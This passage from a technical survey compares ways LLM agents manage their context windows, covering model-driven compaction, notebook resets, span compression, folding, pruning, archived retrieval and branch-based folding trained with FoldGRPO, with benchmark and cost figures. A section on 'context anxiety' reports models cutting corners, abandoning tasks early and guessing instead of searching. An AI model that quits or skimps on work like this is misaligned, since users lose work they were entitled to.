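A fairer comparison is with summaries every 16,000 tokens, because Li and colleagues gave that method nearly the same total number of tokens as SelfCompact. SelfCompact scored higher in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Averaged over three benchmarks, it led by 7.2 points for Qwen3.5-9B and by 1.5 to 3.6 points for the other three models. The rubric again made a difference on one benchmark, where Qwen3-4B scored 45.5% with the tool and rubric, 40.9% with the tool alone and 41.4% with summaries at fixed intervals.

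Li and colleagues also examined how fixed summaries affected that model's answers. Over 12 rounds of summarising, 1,486 answers changed from wrong to right and 1,009 changed from right to wrong, so 40.4% of the changes were for the worse. The share of all summaries followed by a change for the worse was lower, since many left the answer as it was. After each summary, the harness also told the model to improve on its previous attempt, perhaps by trying another proof, so some answers would probably have changed even with a perfect summary.

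The potential gain from better timing was estimated with an oracle, a method with access to information that a real agent lacks. The oracle skipped the summary whenever the current answer was correct and otherwise followed the fixed schedule. It scored 52.9%, against 41.4% for the fixed schedule. This 11.5-point difference overstates what better timing alone could add, because it includes the value of knowing which answers are right, and a model that knew its answer was correct could simply stop working.

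SelfCompact's rubric does nearly the opposite of the oracle. It triggers compaction as soon as the model states a final answer, right or wrong, and relies on the summary to preserve that answer.

### Newer models with two tools and a paragraph of guidance

Li and colleagues tested only open-weight models and suggested that stronger ones might not need a rubric. *CTXAgent* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, October 2026) examined this with seven newer models. Its harness gives the model two tools. One replaces the history, up to a point the model chooses, with a summary the model writes. The other replaces individual tool results with one-line notes. The harness archives what it removes, and the agent can restore it.

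The guidance is a single paragraph in the system prompt, identical for every model. It tells the model to compact when it has finished a substantial piece of work and the next piece doesn't need the details. It also tells the model that each edit invalidates part of the prompt cache, and that it must preserve facts and standing instructions from the user. The harness adds a one-line reminder after every 25 rounds of tool calls or 20,000 new tokens, which the model can ignore. The model therefore decides when to compact and how much, with automatic rules as a fallback.

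Each session resembles a long chat where a user moves between tasks. The mixed sessions have 101 to 115 turns and combine programming exercises with multi-step scientific coding problems, whose later steps use functions from earlier turns. The hard sessions have 35 or 36 turns and combine tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 4.0 with more scientific problems. Each model in the table ran three sessions of each kind it attempted, and it ran each session once with the context tools and once without any compression.

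| Model | Compactions, three mixed sessions | Cost, mixed | Steps passed, mixed | Cost, hard | Tasks passed, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | −43% | 80 → 77 | −16% | 35 → 39 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 23 | −31% | 72 → 71 | −58% | 34 → 37 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25 | −48% | 76 → 71 | not run | not run |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5 | +2% | 69 → 70 | −19% | 35 → 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3 | −16% | 73 → 65 | +15% | 32 → 32 |
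| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | −1% | 49 → 50 | −6% | 31 → 29 |
| Muse Wonder | 0 | +20% | 56 → 53 | not run | not run |

*Change when the model manages its own context. Steps are out of 80 scientific coding steps, and tasks out of 51 steps and software tasks.*

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol managed their context best, cutting costs in both kinds of session while solving about as many problems. In the mixed sessions, Opus compacted its context three or four times, always between tasks, and its summaries were only 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. Its context never exceeded 80,000 tokens, compared with up to 244,000 without compaction.

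The weaker results have several causes. Sonnet 5.5 compacted in only one of its three mixed sessions. In those sessions, Haiku 5.5 and Muse Wonder used only the tool that writes one-line notes, which removed little text and still invalidated part of the cache. Most of Muse Wonder's extra cost came from cache failures unrelated to the edits. Fable 5.1 kept its context much smaller but saved nothing in the mixed sessions because its cached input is cheap. It would have saved 17% if cached input cost a twentieth of the normal price, as it does for several of the other models.

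Self-management did little visible harm to the models' memory. Busch and colleagues planted facts in the sessions and asked about them up to 90 turns later. All seven models recalled every fact when they managed their own context. The losses on scientific coding steps could be more serious, especially for Sonnet and Astra, but three sessions per condition are too few to rule out chance.

As with SelfCompact, the savings look large when the comparison is with no compression. Busch and colleagues also ran the same sessions through deployed harnesses that compact at a threshold. With Opus 5.5, CTXAgent solved about as many tasks as Claude Code and cost 34% less than Claude Code with a 200,000-token window. It also cost around 30% less on the hard sessions and in one session of 212 turns. On the hard sessions, however, the open-source harness OpenCode cost about as much as CTXAgent.

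Frequent, long summaries can cost more than the rereading they prevent. GPT-6.1 Sol cost 16% more on the mixed sessions when it managed its own context than it did in Codex, OpenAI's harness. Sol compacted often and wrote much longer summaries than Opus. In the 212-turn session, it produced five times as much output as it did in Codex and cost $26.29 instead of $12.14.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of timing, because the harnesses also differ in their prompts and tools. Opus typically compacted at about 70,000 tokens, while Claude Code did so at about 168,000. A simple threshold at 70,000 might have saved just as much, but Busch and colleagues didn't test one.

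### Comparing both approaches in one harness

Devoto and colleagues compared the two approaches within NOOA, NVIDIA's open-source agent harness, in November 2026. In the model-driven version, the model calls `collapse` with the first and last events of the stretch to replace and a summary it has written. NOOA archives the originals, which the model can retrieve by their labels. The model sees how full its context is, has instructions to consider compacting only once usage reaches 85%, and receives a warning near the limit. In the harness-driven version, NOOA summarises the history when usage reaches 80%, keeping the initial instructions and the ten latest events.

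The study used 90 questions about US government finances from OfficeQA Pro v2, which require reading long documents, and 22 machine-learning competitions from MLE-bench Lite. It ran four models with context limits between 8,000 and 512,000 tokens. The small limits simulate much longer tasks by forcing the agent to compress its context often.

On the finance questions with a 32,000-token limit, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 56% when it managed its own context and 21% under the harness's rule. Kimi K3 scored 43% and 41% respectively, and processed 41% fewer input tokens in total when it managed its own context. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained less. Claude Opus 5.5 did worse managing its own context than under the harness's rule at small limits, and about the same at large ones. For the models that benefited, the advantage shrank as the limit grew. On the machine-learning competitions, letting the model manage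 its own context made little difference except at the tightest limits.

GPT's result shows that control over context can be very valuable when space is short, but part of the difference may come from the poor rule of keeping ten recent events word for word, which can fill most of a 32,000-token context when those events include long documents. The result is therefore weaker evidence about agents with windows of several hundred thousand tokens.

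The models also used the tool very differently. GPT, Kimi and DeepSeek compacted in 42 to 53% of tasks, and Opus in only 4%. GPT's compactions typically reduced the context to less than a third of its size, while the other models' typically left it at about half or more. Deep cuts are less risky when the agent can recover what it removed, and GPT went back to the archived material most often, after 19% of its compactions, compared with 7% for Kimi and 3% for DeepSeek.

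When Devoto and colleagues removed the instruction about 85%, Kimi and DeepSeek compacted much earlier. Kimi's typical first compaction moved from 84% to 29% of a 128,000-token limit, and DeepSeek's moved from 83% to 40% of a 256,000-token limit. Without the instruction, both models scored about 8 points lower than under the harness's rule at limits of 128,000 tokens and above. Devoto and colleagues suggest that training may encourage early compaction, since the developers of Kimi K3 penalised overly long attempts. GPT was less sensitive to the instruction, and its accuracy did not change by a comparable amount.

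Devoto and colleagues also built a prototype that handles edits in the middle of the history with less computation, by reusing stored results for the unchanged text after the edit. It reduced newly processed input by 4 to 15% per request with no measurable loss of accuracy, but they tested it with only one open model.

### Whether models still need a rubric

The newer studies partly overturn the finding that models need a rubric. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol managed long coding sessions well without having to answer a rubric's questions first. Other models in the same study barely compacted or gained little from it, which fits the earlier finding. Neither study gave these models SelfCompact's rubric, so it is unclear whether it would have helped the ones that struggled.

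However, the newer models all worked with guidance. The paragraph in CTXAgent describes when to compact and what to preserve, so it partly serves as a rubric. The reminders prompt the model to consider whether to compact, but it doesn't have to stop and answer.

The wording of the guidance seems to matter a lot. Opus 5.5 was one of the best managers in CTXAgent, where the guidance was to compact at task boundaries. In NOOA, where the instruction was to wait until 85%, it almost never compacted. Without that instruction, it compacted regularly, typically at 16% of a 128,000-token limit. The tasks in CTXAgent and NOOA also differed, and a single research question has fewer natural boundaries than a chat covering many jobs. Even so, a low rate of compaction under one prompt is weak evidence that a model can't manage its context.

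A developer can also train the model to choose when to summarise, as *AutoCompact* (2026) does for coding agents. But better timing doesn't solve every problem. SelfCompact always rewrites the whole history, and *Context Language Models* (Shao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that summary-based methods could lose or invent details even in simple tests. In one test, a model had to track a Sudoku board as a user entered moves. Methods that couldn't edit the context in place had to rewrite the whole board after every move.

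### Stopping early near the limit

A model that knows its context is limited may also finish too soon. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, observed this in 2025 while rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nolan reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) that the model began summarising its work and making quicker decisions as it approached its limit. It sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished even with plenty of room left. It consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, though it gave very precise figures.

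Cognition called this behaviour "context anxiety". To fix it, the company switched on the model's 1-million-token window but capped use at 200,000 tokens. The model then never came near the end of its window, and it went back to working normally.

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, measured a related problem with six models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. The models sometimes gave up and wrote that the solution would be too long, even though all the puzzles fitted within their token limits. This accounted for 73.4% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66.3% of DeepSeek R1's, but only 10.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

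After each attempt, the researchers asked the model how many tokens its solution had needed. Models overestimated by about 24% on average when they had expressed this worry and underestimated by 19% when they had not. Attempts with the worry were also less accurate, even after controlling for the model and the puzzle's difficulty. Training on successful solutions that didn't express the worry reduced the behaviour by more than half, so it isn't a fixed limit on what the models can do. The puzzle involved no tools or growing history, so it is better evidence about how models misjudge the size of a task than about what happens as an agent's context fills.

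Summarising doesn't always stop a model from wrapping up early. Anthropic found that compaction alone was not enough for Sonnet 4.5 on long coding tasks, because the model continued in the same session. Anthropic's engineers instead cleared the context completely and started a fresh agent with a written handover. This worked, but made each run slower and more complicated. When they used the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the early stopping had largely gone, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the resets as "dead weight".

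Similar behaviour later appeared under different conditions. With a 64,000-token limit, Opus 5.5 usually gave its answer straight away when NOOA warned it that its context was nearly full, while the other three models mostly compacted and continued. Some of those answers may have been ready anyway, but at small limits Opus also scored lower than it did under the harness's rule, which would fit with it stopping too early.

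CTXAgent doesn't show the model how much space remains, and Opus worked through a 212-turn session in it. Showing the count may therefore be part of the problem, although neither study tested this. In *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, Xu, Li and Zhang (2026) argue instead for showing models more information, because a model cannot reliably tell from its prompt alone how much space it has left or how much each part of the history takes up.

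## Choosing what to compress and getting it back

SelfCompact lets the model help decide when to summarise, but each summary replaces the entire history. Other systems also let the model choose which part of the history to remove, from everything down to a single tool result. Suppose the agent in the bug hunt has just ruled out the file parser at call 30, with 60,000 tokens in its context. It could act in four ways.

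| Action | What the agent does | What remains in the context |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to a notebook | Clears the whole history, apart from notes it made along the way | The task and perhaps 500 tokens of notes |
| Summarise all earlier turns | Writes one summary of calls 1 to 30 | The task and a summary of perhaps 2,000 tokens |
| Compress a chosen span | Replaces calls 5 to 29 with a 1,000-token summary | Calls 1 to 4, the summary and call 30, or 11,000 tokens |
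| Edit individual items | Deletes the file it read at call 5 and has since rewritten | Everything else, or 58,000 tokens |

Finer actions preserve more of the original text, but with a prompt cache they can cost more than they save. Assume again that cached input costs a tenth as much as fresh input, and output costs five times as much as fresh input. If the agent compresses calls 5 to 29, the provider has to process only 3,000 tokens afresh, and the agent recovers the cost by the third call afterwards. Deleting only the old file removes 2,000 tokens but forces the provider to reprocess the 50,000 tokens after it, and the agent would need about 255 calls to recover that cost. The deletion could still be worthwhile because the old version might mislead the agent, but it makes more sense as part of a larger edit.

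### Resetting to a notebook

Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Lose the Thread*, give the agent one tool for keeping a notebook and another for resetting its context. The agent can add, update or delete two types of notebook entry. A progress entry states the goal and lists each sub-task as pending, completed or failed. A fact entry records something the agent has confirmed and its source. To reset its context, the agent gives a reason and describes where the task stands. The harness then deletes the conversation and restarts the agent with the task, the notebook and that description.

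The agent chooses when to use each tool. In the bug hunt, it would note that the parser works and copy out the useful error message before resetting, because it would lose anything it hadn't written down.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on 103 GAIA questions. They also trained the small model Qwen3-8B to use the tools, first on runs by Claude Sonnet 4 and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

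| Qwen3-8B agent | Accuracy | Input tokens per run | Model calls per run | Resets per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 19.4% | 1,078,000 | 45.3 | none |
| Notebook and reset, no training | 20.4% | 314,000 | 21.8 | 4.3 |
| After training on Claude's runs | 41.6% | 153,000 | 15.9 | 0.21 |
| After reinforcement learning | 42.8% | 136,000 | 15.2 | 0.21 |

The comparison without training is the fairest, and it shows a large saving with almost no change in accuracy. The trained agent did far better, but Zhu and colleagues didn't train a ReAct agent on similar data, so the improvement may come largely from learning to search as Claude does. The trained agent also reset its context only about once in every five runs. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent that has written down its plan and findings stops looking for them again, so it accumulates less clutter.

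Claude Sonnet 4 benefited without any training, rising from 60.2% to 65.0% on GAIA and from 22.7% to 30.7% on 150 BrowseComp questions. One of those BrowseComp questions required the agent to identify a company and then use its home city to find a band. The ReAct agent wrongly settled on Coca-Cola at turn 5 and spent over thirty turns searching for a band and song to match. The agent with the notebook recorded each link after confirming it, including the right company, Bumble Bee Seafoods, and reached the answer in 36 turns.

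A reset also makes it harder for the agent to notice its own mistakes. Zhu and colleagues altered facts in the notebook during runs that had otherwise succeeded. The agent often noticed the contradiction when the original search results were still in its context, but it never recovered when the altered fact had been recorded before a reset, because the evidence was gone. They observed this in individual cases and give no rates.

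### Compressing a chosen span

Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MeM*, let a coding agent compress any continuous run of steps. The harness numbers each step and shows the agent how much context it has left. To compress, the agent calls `compress` with five arguments:

- `analysis`, its assessment of progress so far
- `start_step_number` and `end_step_number`, which mark the span
- `content`, the summary that replaces the span
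- `remaining_work`, a list of what is left to do

If *x<sub>i</sub>* is step *i* with its result, *s* and *e* the start and end of the span, *c* the summary and *f* the remaining work, then the history changes as follows:

$$(q, x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}) \rightarrow (q, x_1, \ldots, x_{s-1},\, c,\, x_{e+1}, \ldots, x_{t-1},\, f)$$

In the bug hunt, the agent could call `compress` with a start of 5 and an end of 29. In the summary, it would state that the parser is not at fault, quote the error message and describe the rewritten file. It could later compress that summary along with newer steps.

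To create training examples, Gao and colleagues had Qwen3-Coder-30B work on software issues while GPT-5.1 decided when to compress and wrote the arguments for each compression. GPT-5.1 looked for finished sub-tasks, stretches of low-value output and signs that the agent had lost track of the problem. Once only 20% of the context remained, the harness also forced compressions at random. Gao and colleagues kept only runs that solved the issue, and excluded compressions that removed less than 20% or more than 80% of the chosen span. They fine-tuned the model on these runs and then applied reinforcement learning.

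| Qwen3-Coder-30B on SWE-bench Verified | Context limit | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 32,000 | 38.6% |
| ReAct | 256,000 | 51.6% |
| GPT-5.1 manages the context, no training | 32,000 | 58.4% |
| The model manages its own, after fine-tuning | 32,000 | 58.8% |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 32,000 | 60.2% |

The trained model beat a ReAct agent that had eight times the context, but it processed only 5% fewer tokens in total and took 23.5% more steps. Part of the improvement with GPT-5.1 may come from a stronger model reviewing the code, because its instructions included checking the agent's work for errors while preparing each compression.

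Training helped a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, much more than the tool did. It solved 7.0% of tasks as a ReAct agent before training and 43.4% after training, with the tool. When Gao and colleagues removed the tool and gave the trained model a 256,000-token window, it still solved 37.6%. Its training used successful runs by the larger Qwen model, from which it presumably learned a lot about fixing software.

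Two further tests examined these choices with the 30B model. Compressing only at a threshold lowered the result to 57.4%, and always summarising the whole history lowered it to 57.6%. These differences are small for a test of 500 tasks. Even after training aimed at earlier compression, only 14.7% of the 30B model's compressions were proactive, or made before space was running out.

### Folding at every step

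*AgentFold* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a web agent that has to manage its context at every step. The agent sees the task, summaries of earlier steps and the full text of only its latest step. Before its next tool call, it has to summarize that step, and it chooses how far back the summary reaches.

At step *t*, the agent chooses a range of steps [*k*, *t* − 1] and writes a summary to replace them. If *k* = *t* − 1, the new summary covers one step and earlier summaries stay as they are. If *k* is lower, the agent merges the latest step with earlier summaries. A summary can therefore cover one important discovery or a long failed search. In one example, the agent recognised at step 17 that its approach since step 6 was a dead end. It replaced those eleven steps with a single conclusion and tried a different search.

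This design avoids repeatedly summarising the same detail. Ye and colleagues illustrate the danger by assuming a 1% chance of losing a detail each time an agent rewrites its full history. The chance that the detail survives 100 rewrites is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 36.6\%$$

and after 500 rewrites it is below 1%. In AgentFold, a detail in its own summary faces this risk only when the agent merges that summary with others. The agent still has to compress each new result after seeing it once, before it knows what later steps will need. In the bug hunt, it would have to reduce the file from call 5 to a summary at once, and would probably have to reread the file to edit it at call 20.

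Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B on runs in this format because even the strongest models couldn't produce it reliably from a prompt. By turn 100, the agent's average context had grown from about 3,500 to 7,000 tokens, 92% smaller than a ReAct agent's. It scored 36.2% on BrowseComp, ahead of the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 at 30.0%. These results show that an agent can do well with very little context. How much folding improved accuracy is unclear, because the two models were trained differently and the main results don't include the same model with ReAct or ordinary summaries.

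### Editing individual records

The steps an agent no longer needs may be scattered through its history, so *Memory as Action* (Zhang, Shu and colleagues, 2025) gives each record of a tool call and its result a label. The agent can then use the `Prune&Write` action to delete a set of records by label and add a note at the end of the history. In the bug hunt, the agent could delete the outdated file from call 5 and the wrong guess from call 10, then write a note explaining why the guess was wrong.

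Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B with this action on tasks that combine up to three separate questions, and tested it on tasks with up to eight. It answered 59.1% of the questions correctly and used 82,000 tokens per task. A model with similar training but no way to prune answered 51.4% correctly and used 193,000. On single-question tasks, the two models were almost equal, at 53.7% and 53.5%.

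The trained model typically removed about two records while working on a question and about six after finishing one. It kept most of its advantage when Zhang and colleagues made it prune every five turns instead, reaching 58.2% accuracy and using 70,000 tokens. The fixed schedule did slightly better than the model's own timing on tasks with two questions but worse on tasks with eight (51.6% against 54.3%). As with SWE-MeM, being able to remove text seems to matter more than choosing when to remove it.

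Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can't recover the original text after pruning it, and might delete something that becomes important later. An archive would address this problem.

### Hiding text and restoring it

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early version of this idea. It treats the context window like a computer's limited main memory and gives the model functions to move text to and from outside storage.

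*Sculptor* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to long texts that a model receives at the start of a task. The model has six tools. One divides the text into labelled fragments, one summarises a fragment, one replaces a fragment with a marker, and one restores the original. The fifth searches for exact words, and the sixth shows more of the text around a match.

Without any training, these tools raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 67.0% to 94.0% on questions that required connecting several scattered facts. On a second test, the model had to report the latest value of each of 46 items after up to 256 updates per item. Claude's average score rose from 84.0% to 89.9%, although it fell on the shortest texts, where there was little to remove. DeepSeek-V3's average on the same test didn't improve, and its results at individual lengths rose or fell by more than 20 points.

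These results depended on instructions written for each test. Having fine controls evidently wasn't enough for Claude Sonnet 4 to choose the right ones. When it had only general instructions, 90.7% of its tool calls on the updating test were searches. It used up its 20 permitted calls trying to look up every item among hundreds of old values, when it could have folded those values away.

### How ACM stores and searches the history

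Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *ACM*, use only two tools, which makes the choice simpler. ACM stands for Agentic Context Management. It works as follows:

1. The agent calls `manage_context`, which takes no arguments.
2. The harness saves all the messages since the previous such call to a numbered file.
3. A summariser model condenses them into at most 4,096 tokens. The summary covers established facts, possible answers, ideas already ruled out, open questions and a specific next step.
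4. The summary replaces the messages, under the same number as the file. Earlier summaries stay unchanged.
5. If the agent needs a detail later, it calls `query_memory` with the number of a summary and a question. A model reads the saved messages and returns the relevant facts as a short list.

The working model therefore chooses when to compress, and the harness sets the range. In the bug hunt, the agent might compress its history at call 30 and hit a similar error at call 50. It could then use summary 1 to retrieve the full text of the first error message, without bringing back the other 60,000 tokens.

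Li, Ming and colleagues also trained a student model, Qwen3.5-9B, to use these tools at better moments. The student attempted each task with and without the tools. A much larger teacher model from the same family then reviewed the failed attempts, with access to the correct answers.

In attempts without the tools, the teacher found the earliest point where compressing would have helped, such as when the student kept repeating similar searches, and inserted a compression call there with a reason. In attempts with the tools, it looked for premature compressions. If the student already had enough evidence, the teacher replaced the call with a final answer. Otherwise it replaced the call with a new search or with a step that opened a document the student had seen only in a preview. Filters checked that the teacher's reasons didn't reveal the answer.

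The student then continued from the changed step. During training, it learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each token the student wrote. This method, called on-policy distillation, trains the student on situations that it gets into itself.

| Qwen3.5-9B agent | BrowseComp-Plus | DeepSearchQA | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 57.0% | 36.7% | 48.9% |
| ReSum, summaries at a threshold | 60.8% | 37.1% | 47.5% |
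| ACON, summaries at a threshold | 61.4% | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| ACM, no training | 63.5% | 40.5% | 50.8% |
| ACM, after training | 72.7% | 42.5% | 53.0% |

The paper's headline gains of 27%, 16% and 8% are relative to ReAct's scores. In percentage points, they are 15.7, 5.8 and 4.1.

### Where ACM's gains come from

Without training, ACM beat the better threshold summariser by 2.1 to 2.8 points. On the 150 BrowseComp-Plus test questions, the gain is about three questions. The consistency across all three benchmarks is encouraging, but the ReAct agent also had different instructions. The model was told to keep searching when it lacked confidence only in the version with memory tools. This difference probably explains little of the gain, because Xia and colleagues found that similar prompting barely reduced early stopping.

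Training had a much larger effect on BrowseComp-Plus (9.2 points) than on the other two benchmarks (2.0 and 2.2 points). The training set included 680 other questions from BrowseComp-Plus and none from DeepSearchQA, so the student may have learned a good deal about searching that benchmark's documents. Distillation also covered everything the student wrote, including its searches and reasoning, not only its decisions about context.

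A useful control would be the same distillation without the context tools. Li, Ming and colleagues instead trained the student on successful runs by GPT-5.5. With ACM's tools available, that version scored 62.3% on BrowseComp-Plus, slightly below the untrained student, and 54.2% on SWE-bench Verified, slightly above the ACM-trained one. Copying a strong model apparently isn't enough to improve search, but the comparison doesn't distinguish learning to manage context from learning to search well.

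On BrowseComp-Plus, the trained agent also made 46.2 tool calls per question, compared with 19.5 for ReAct, while its average peak context fell from 63,000 to 54,000 tokens. The paper reports peak tokens but not total tokens or prices. The agent may well have cost more to run, since it made more than twice as many tool calls and also called the summariser.

Training made the agent more reliable. When it attempted each question four times, the share of questions it answered correctly every time rose more than the share it answered correctly at least once. Much of the benefit came from questions it could already solve occasionally.

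### What "lossless" means

Li, Ming and colleagues call their compression lossless because the original messages remain on disk, but the agent works from its context, where the summary omits as much as any other summary would. To recover a detail, the agent has to suspect that the detail exists, choose the right summary and ask a suitable question.

Suppose a warning about text encoding appeared at call 12 of the bug hunt and seemed irrelevant. If the summary mentions the warning, the agent can ask for its exact wording at call 50. Otherwise, the agent has no reason to ask, even when the warning would explain the bug.

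ACM's search tool for BrowseComp-Plus reduces this problem. If a search returns a document that the agent saw before a compression, the tool shows a short preview and a suggestion to query the earlier summary. The coding tools have no such reminder, but a coding agent can often reread the file or rerun the command.

Retrieval also costs money. For each query in the bug hunt, a model would read up to 60,000 saved tokens, and it couldn't reuse the agent's cache because its prompt begins differently. At the prices assumed earlier, one query would cost as much as reading the same text from the cache ten times. An agent that expects to consult a passage often should keep it in context.

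In one of the paper's examples, the trained agent used retrieval to identify a restaurant, California Pizza Kitchen, named in the acknowledgements of a doctoral thesis. It worked through 222,000 tokens of history, alternating between compressing and querying. Without compression, it would have passed its 128,000-token limit at turn 47. The untrained model failed the question in all four attempts.

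It is still unclear how much retrieval adds in general, because Li, Ming and colleagues don't compare ACM with a version that lacks `query_memory`. In the NOOA harness, models went back to their archives after fewer than a fifth of compactions. The summaries may have been good enough, or the models may not have realised what was missing.

### Why GPT-5.5 hardly used the tools

When Li, Ming and colleagues gave the same two tools to GPT-5.5, it made almost no calls to either on BrowseComp-Plus. They suggest that even strong models may not manage their context without training for it. But they note that a strong model can solve many of these tasks without managing its context, and results from the other strong models they tested support this explanation. Without context tools, Qwen3.5-397B scored 65.3% with an average peak of 51,000 tokens, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 73.3% with an average peak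 of 72,000. Both averages were well below the 128,000-token window.

Newer GPT models have used similar tools when they had more reason to. GPT-6.1 Sol compacted regularly in CTXAgent's long sessions and in NOOA, where many limits were tight. Lack of need is therefore the more likely explanation for GPT-5.5's behavior, although GPT-6.1 Sol had different training and more guidance. A better test would cover only the questions where GPT-5.5 came close to its limit or went wrong after a long search.

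Very weak models have the opposite problem and stop before they accumulate anything worth compressing. Qwen3-4B-Thinking ended every BrowseComp-Plus run after two turns and scored 3.4%. In one run, after using only 23,000 tokens, it wrote that it could search again, then wrote that it couldn't do real searches and guessed.

### Compressing when the agent is stuck

These systems differ on whether to compress the context of an agent that is going in circles. ACM's teacher treats repeated searches as a reason to compress. Zhu and colleagues' prompt instructs the agent to reset its context after a dead end, and AgentFold's example shows a dead end being folded away. SelfCompact's rubric for search tasks, however, forbids compression when the agent is going in circles.

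The difference may depend on how each system handles its record of failed attempts. SelfCompact discards the history and has no archive, so the agent is likely to repeat an attempt it has forgotten. ACM's summariser has to list the ideas already ruled out, and the full searches remain on disk. Zhu and colleagues' notebook can mark a sub-task as failed. In the bug hunt, a note that the parser passed all its tests would keep the agent from investigating the parser again, while the 25 calls that led to that finding would mostly distract the agent.

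None of these studies compared compressing the context with carrying on when an agent was stuck. Zhu and colleagues found that agents reset their contexts about twice as often in failed runs as in successful ones, both before and after training. They think difficult tasks cause both the resets and the failures, so the figures don't show that resetting did harm.

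## Doing sub-tasks in separate branches

The methods covered so far mostly compress steps that the agent has already taken. In Context-Folding, which Sun and colleagues introduced in October 2025, the model decides before starting a sub-task that its steps will be temporary. It does the work in a branch and brings back only a message.

### How a branch works

The agent has its usual tools and two new ones, `branch` and `return`:

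1. The agent starts in a main thread, which grows like an ordinary ReAct history.
2. When it reaches a sub-task that will take up a lot of context, it calls `branch`. It gives the sub-task a short name and writes instructions that state the goal and any important information.
3. The same model continues in a temporary context, which begins with the whole main thread and the new instructions.
4. When the model finishes the sub-task or can't get any further, it calls `return` with a message about the outcome.
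5. The harness removes every step since the `branch` call and adds the message to the main thread.

This is model-driven management, because the model chooses when to branch, what the branch covers and what the message contains. The harness carries out the removal and prevents a branch from opening further branches.

In the notation used for the ReAct loop, the model draws each action from

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta\big(\cdot \mid q,\, \mathcal{F}(\tau_{<t})\big)$$

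Here τ<sub>&lt;t</sub> is the trajectory before step *t*, and the folding function 𝓕 cuts out the steps inside every finished branch.

Suppose the agent in the bug hunt calls `branch` at call 4, with instructions to find out whether the file parser causes the bug. Inside the branch it reads a file at call 5, makes a wrong guess at call 10 and rewrites the file at call 20. At call 30 it calls `return`. For call 31 the model sees

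$$\mathcal{F}(\tau_{<31}) = (a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, a_3, o_3, a_4, o_{30})$$

where *a*<sub>4</sub> is the `branch` call and *o*<sub>30</sub> is the returned message. If the instructions and the message take 500 tokens each, the context grows to 56,500 tokens inside the branch and then drops to 7,000. The rewritten file is still on disk, because folding removes text and doesn't undo actions.

In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, an agent had to identify a research publication from a list of clues. Its first candidate met only some of the conditions, so it widened the search and found the right one. The agent used four branches, which reduced 107,000 tokens of work to a main thread of 6,000 tokens.

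### Rolling back the prompt cache

Removing a branch avoids the reprocessing that other deletions cause, because a branch is always the newest part of the context. Once the harness removes it, the remaining text matches what the provider cached before the branch began, so the model only has to process the returned message. Sun and colleagues describe this as rolling the cache back to the branch point.

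To branch, the agent still has to write the instructions and the message and make two extra calls, which costs about 13,000 units in the bug hunt at the prices assumed earlier. Each later call rereads 7,000 tokens from the cache instead of 56,000, saving 4,900 units, so the branch has recovered its cost by the third call after it ends.

### How FoldGRPO trains the agent

Sun and colleagues applied a method they call FoldGRPO to train the open-weight model Seed-OSS-36B to use branches. It extends GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each task several times. An attempt earns a reward *R* of 1 if the answer is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Training makes the model's choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

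FoldGRPO also applies penalties to particular parts of an attempt. If *Q<sub>i,t</sub>* is the penalty on token *t* of attempt *i*, the training signal for that token, called its advantage, is

$$A_{i,t} = \frac{\min\big(1,\, \max(0,\, R_i + Q_{i,t})\big) - \mu_R}{\sigma_R}$$

The minimum and maximum keep the sum of reward and penalty between 0 and 1, while μ<sub>R</sub> and σ<sub>R</sub> are the mean and standard deviation of the reward over all attempts at the same task. The last column of the table shows the advantage in a successful attempt when half of the attempts succeed, which makes the mean and standard deviation both 0.5.

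| Behaviour | Tokens affected | Penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the below | None | 0 | +1 |
| The main thread exceeds half the context limit | The whole main thread | −1 | −1 |
| A branch strays outside its sub-task | The whole branch | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| A tool call fails | The turn with the failed call | −1 | −1 |

A token in a failed attempt also has an advantage of −1, so doing too much work in the main thread counts against the tokens involved as heavily as a wrong answer does. Straying outside a sub-task only reduces the credit for success. The penalties have no effect in failed attempts, where the reward is already 0.

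For training, an attempt with five branches becomes six sequences, one for the main thread and one for each branch, and all six share the same reward. Apart from the penalties, a branch that found the answer gets no more credit than one that found nothing. Each message also changes what the model will see later, which complicates reinforcement learning. *FoldAct* (Shao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem.

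Ordinary GRPO made the agent more accurate but worse at folding. On BrowseComp-Plus, its average main thread grew from about 12,000 to 22,000 tokens, and the share of runs that finished within the context limit fell from 80.6% to 73.8%. With FoldGRPO, the main thread averaged under 8,000 tokens and 93.5% of runs finished within the limit.

### Where the improvement comes from

Sun and colleagues used the same base model and training data for all the agents in this table.

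| Seed-OSS-36B agent | Context limit | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, trained with GRPO | 32,000 | 44.6% | 48.0% |
| ReAct, trained with GRPO | 327,000 | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Summaries, trained with GRPO | 32,000 | 52.7% | 55.0% |
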